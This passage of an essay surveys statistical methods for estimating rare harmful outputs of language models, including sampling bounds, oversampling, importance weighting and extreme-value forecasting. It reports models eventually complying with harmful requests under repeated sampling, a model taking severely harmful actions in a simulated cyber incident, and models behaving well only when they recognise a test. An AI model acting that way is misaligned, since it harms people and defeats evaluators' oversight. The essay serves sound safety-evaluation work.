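A modest test can therefore be good evidence of safety for common harms. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, it would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so even a single failure supports the lower rate. For rare harms, a single failure is much more informative than a clean result. A clean result on 100,000 prompts can halve the odds of a rate only if that rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. At 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, that rate would mean 35,000 harmful replies a day.

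The calculation assumes independent prompts, but many suites contain several versions of the same request. If each request appears in ten versions and the results for those versions have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are about as informative as 274 independent ones.

If a model causes no harm in 520 test prompts, we can be 95% confident that its rate of harm on prompts from the same distribution is below 0.57%. Kaur points out that this result gives no limit for deployment unless the evaluator assumes some link between the test and deployment distributions. For example, suppose the model responds to each prompt the same way in both settings, and no kind of prompt is more than eight times as common in deployment as in the test. The limit for deployment is then eight times 0.57%, or about 4.6%.

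### Oversampling risky conversations

Deployment simulation is also poor at finding rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest stratified sampling, in which the developer simulates a larger share of the conversations that seem risky, then corrects for this with importance weights.

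Suppose the true failure rate is 10 in a million, an automated filter marks 1% of conversations as risky, and 90% of failures occur in the marked ones. A developer who simulates 100,000 conversations at random expects one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If half of the conversations come from the marked group, the developer expects 45 failures from that group. The estimate will usually be close to 9 in a million, which is slightly low because the sample probably contains no failures from the unmarked group.

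This depends heavily on the filter. If only half of the failures occur in marked conversations, the estimate will be about 5 in a million most of the time, half the true rate, and nothing in the results will reveal the problem. If an unmarked failure does appear, which is less likely, it counts 99 times as much as a marked one and adds about 20 in a million to the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that such gaps can make an estimate collapse even when the sample contains plenty of failures. Mixing in ordinary samples, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does, keeps the weights bounded but can't recover failures that the sample doesn't contain. Williams and colleagues add that oversampling also fails if a new model's abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out.

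A developer can oversample risky replies as well as risky prompts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse the same request thousands of times and then help. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When each model gave only its most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both helped with 1.6% of requests. After 10,000 random replies per request, Llama had helped at least once with 74% of requests and Qwen with 64%. Grading mistakes may explain part of this rise. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one of the 10,000 replies for about 63% of requests, even if every reply were safe.

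To avoid generating so many replies, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common. They then weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts sampling towards partly written replies that look likely to end in a failure.

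A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful reply was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A small change in a request's wording could therefore matter more than any error in estimating the original rate.

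### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

An evaluator can measure how close each prompt came to causing a failure, without waiting for one to happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model's reply to each test query shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability among many more queries.

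The forecast relies on a pattern: −log p for the riskiest query tends to shrink by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Plotting log(−log p) against the log of the number of queries therefore gives a roughly straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit by least squares. For example, if the line through the test results gives 0.1% for the riskiest query in 100 and 1% for the riskiest in 1,000, −log₁₀ p falls from 3 to 2, and the forecast multiplies it by two thirds for each further tenfold increase in queries.

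| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest query | Probability of failure on that query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.89 | 13% |

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect such a line for many distributions, but not all.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within an order of magnitude of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. However, many of the probabilities they were forecasting were tiny, because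 most of the experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one exact harmful sentence.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed probabilities. This supports the point, made about harm scores, that typical prompts are a poor guide to the riskiest ones.

The tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation, and both sets of queries came from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, say a forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight out to the size of the deployment and the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. They tried the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. It underestimated the worst case for all eleven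 models.

When Schwarzer and Niekum extrapolated from 5,000 prompts to 50,000, the forecasts for four other WildChat scores, including the length and toxicity of replies, were instead too high on average. For one of the four, a similar measure of offensive words, the forecasts were too low on average with only 1,000 test prompts. An evaluator therefore can't correct the method by always adding the same margin.

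The most dangerous errors come from a rare kind of prompt that the test misses. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts it received were optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. When they also drew the test prompts only from the mildest group, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

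Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be very close by standard measures of distance and still have very different extremes. Suppose test scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Deployment is the same except that 2 prompts in a million come from a new group whose scores are about 24 points higher. The score that only one prompt in a million exceeds rises from about 14 to at least 24, but the variance rises by only about 0.1%, so a covariance comparison would hardly detect the shift.

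It works better to assume a limit on how much more common high scores are in deployment than in evaluation. If they are at most ten times as common, the evaluator can allow for the shift by forecasting for ten times as many queries, although the method's other errors remain. Justifying that limit requires knowledge of rare prompts, which the evaluator usually lacks.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead suggest fine-tuning the model so that its highest scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, a version that barely changed the model cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They advise checking the result with measurements not used in training, because training can lower a model's risk score without making it safer.

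### Are difficult test suites the right tool?

Suites of difficult prompts estimate failure rates poorly, but for a severe harm the developer may mainly need to know whether the model will cause it at all. The best argument for using these suites comes from Kaur's extension of the bound to any testing procedure. A procedure's value depends on how well it separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. Suppose expert testers can get a harmful result from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If they can't get one from a given model, the odds that it is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

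A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make a team's failure strong evidence of safety. If the team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by only a third. To measure the 90% figure, the developer has to try the procedure on a model known to be unsafe, and according to Kaur, almost no laboratory reports the result. A hundred prompts that testers adapt as they go count as only one trial.

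A well-aimed scenario can reveal a failure quickly. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions 80% of the time in Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity incident, so three runs would almost certainly have revealed the problem. But Anthropic built that scenario only after the real incidents.

Difficult suites can also become too easy. No model failed OpenAI's challenging prompts for extremism, while the real failure rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Developers need to keep adding prompts that current models fail, even though this makes scores harder to compare over time.

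Stress tests are most useful when past conversations provide no relevant evidence, such as when a model gains a new tool or a dangerous new skill. Williams and colleagues favour simulation for estimating rates but call traditional evaluations crucial for stress-testing and rare risks. Developers check a stress test by running it on a model known to be unsafe. That model should be as good at recognising tests as the model under study. Otherwise the stress test may work on the unsafe model and fail on the model under study only because the latter behaves well when it recognises a test.

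No search can cover every possible input, so failing to find a catastrophic input doesn't prove that none exists. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore argues for methods that estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes it. Parulekar and Liu developed one such method. It uses a network's internal activations to split a very rare event into a chain of more common steps, then multiplies their probabilities. Methods that search through inputs often found no trigger for the rarest events and so estimated their probability as zero. The new method largely avoids this, but its estimates depend on an assumed distribution of activations, and the tests measured how often transformers with one, two or four layers produced a particular token.
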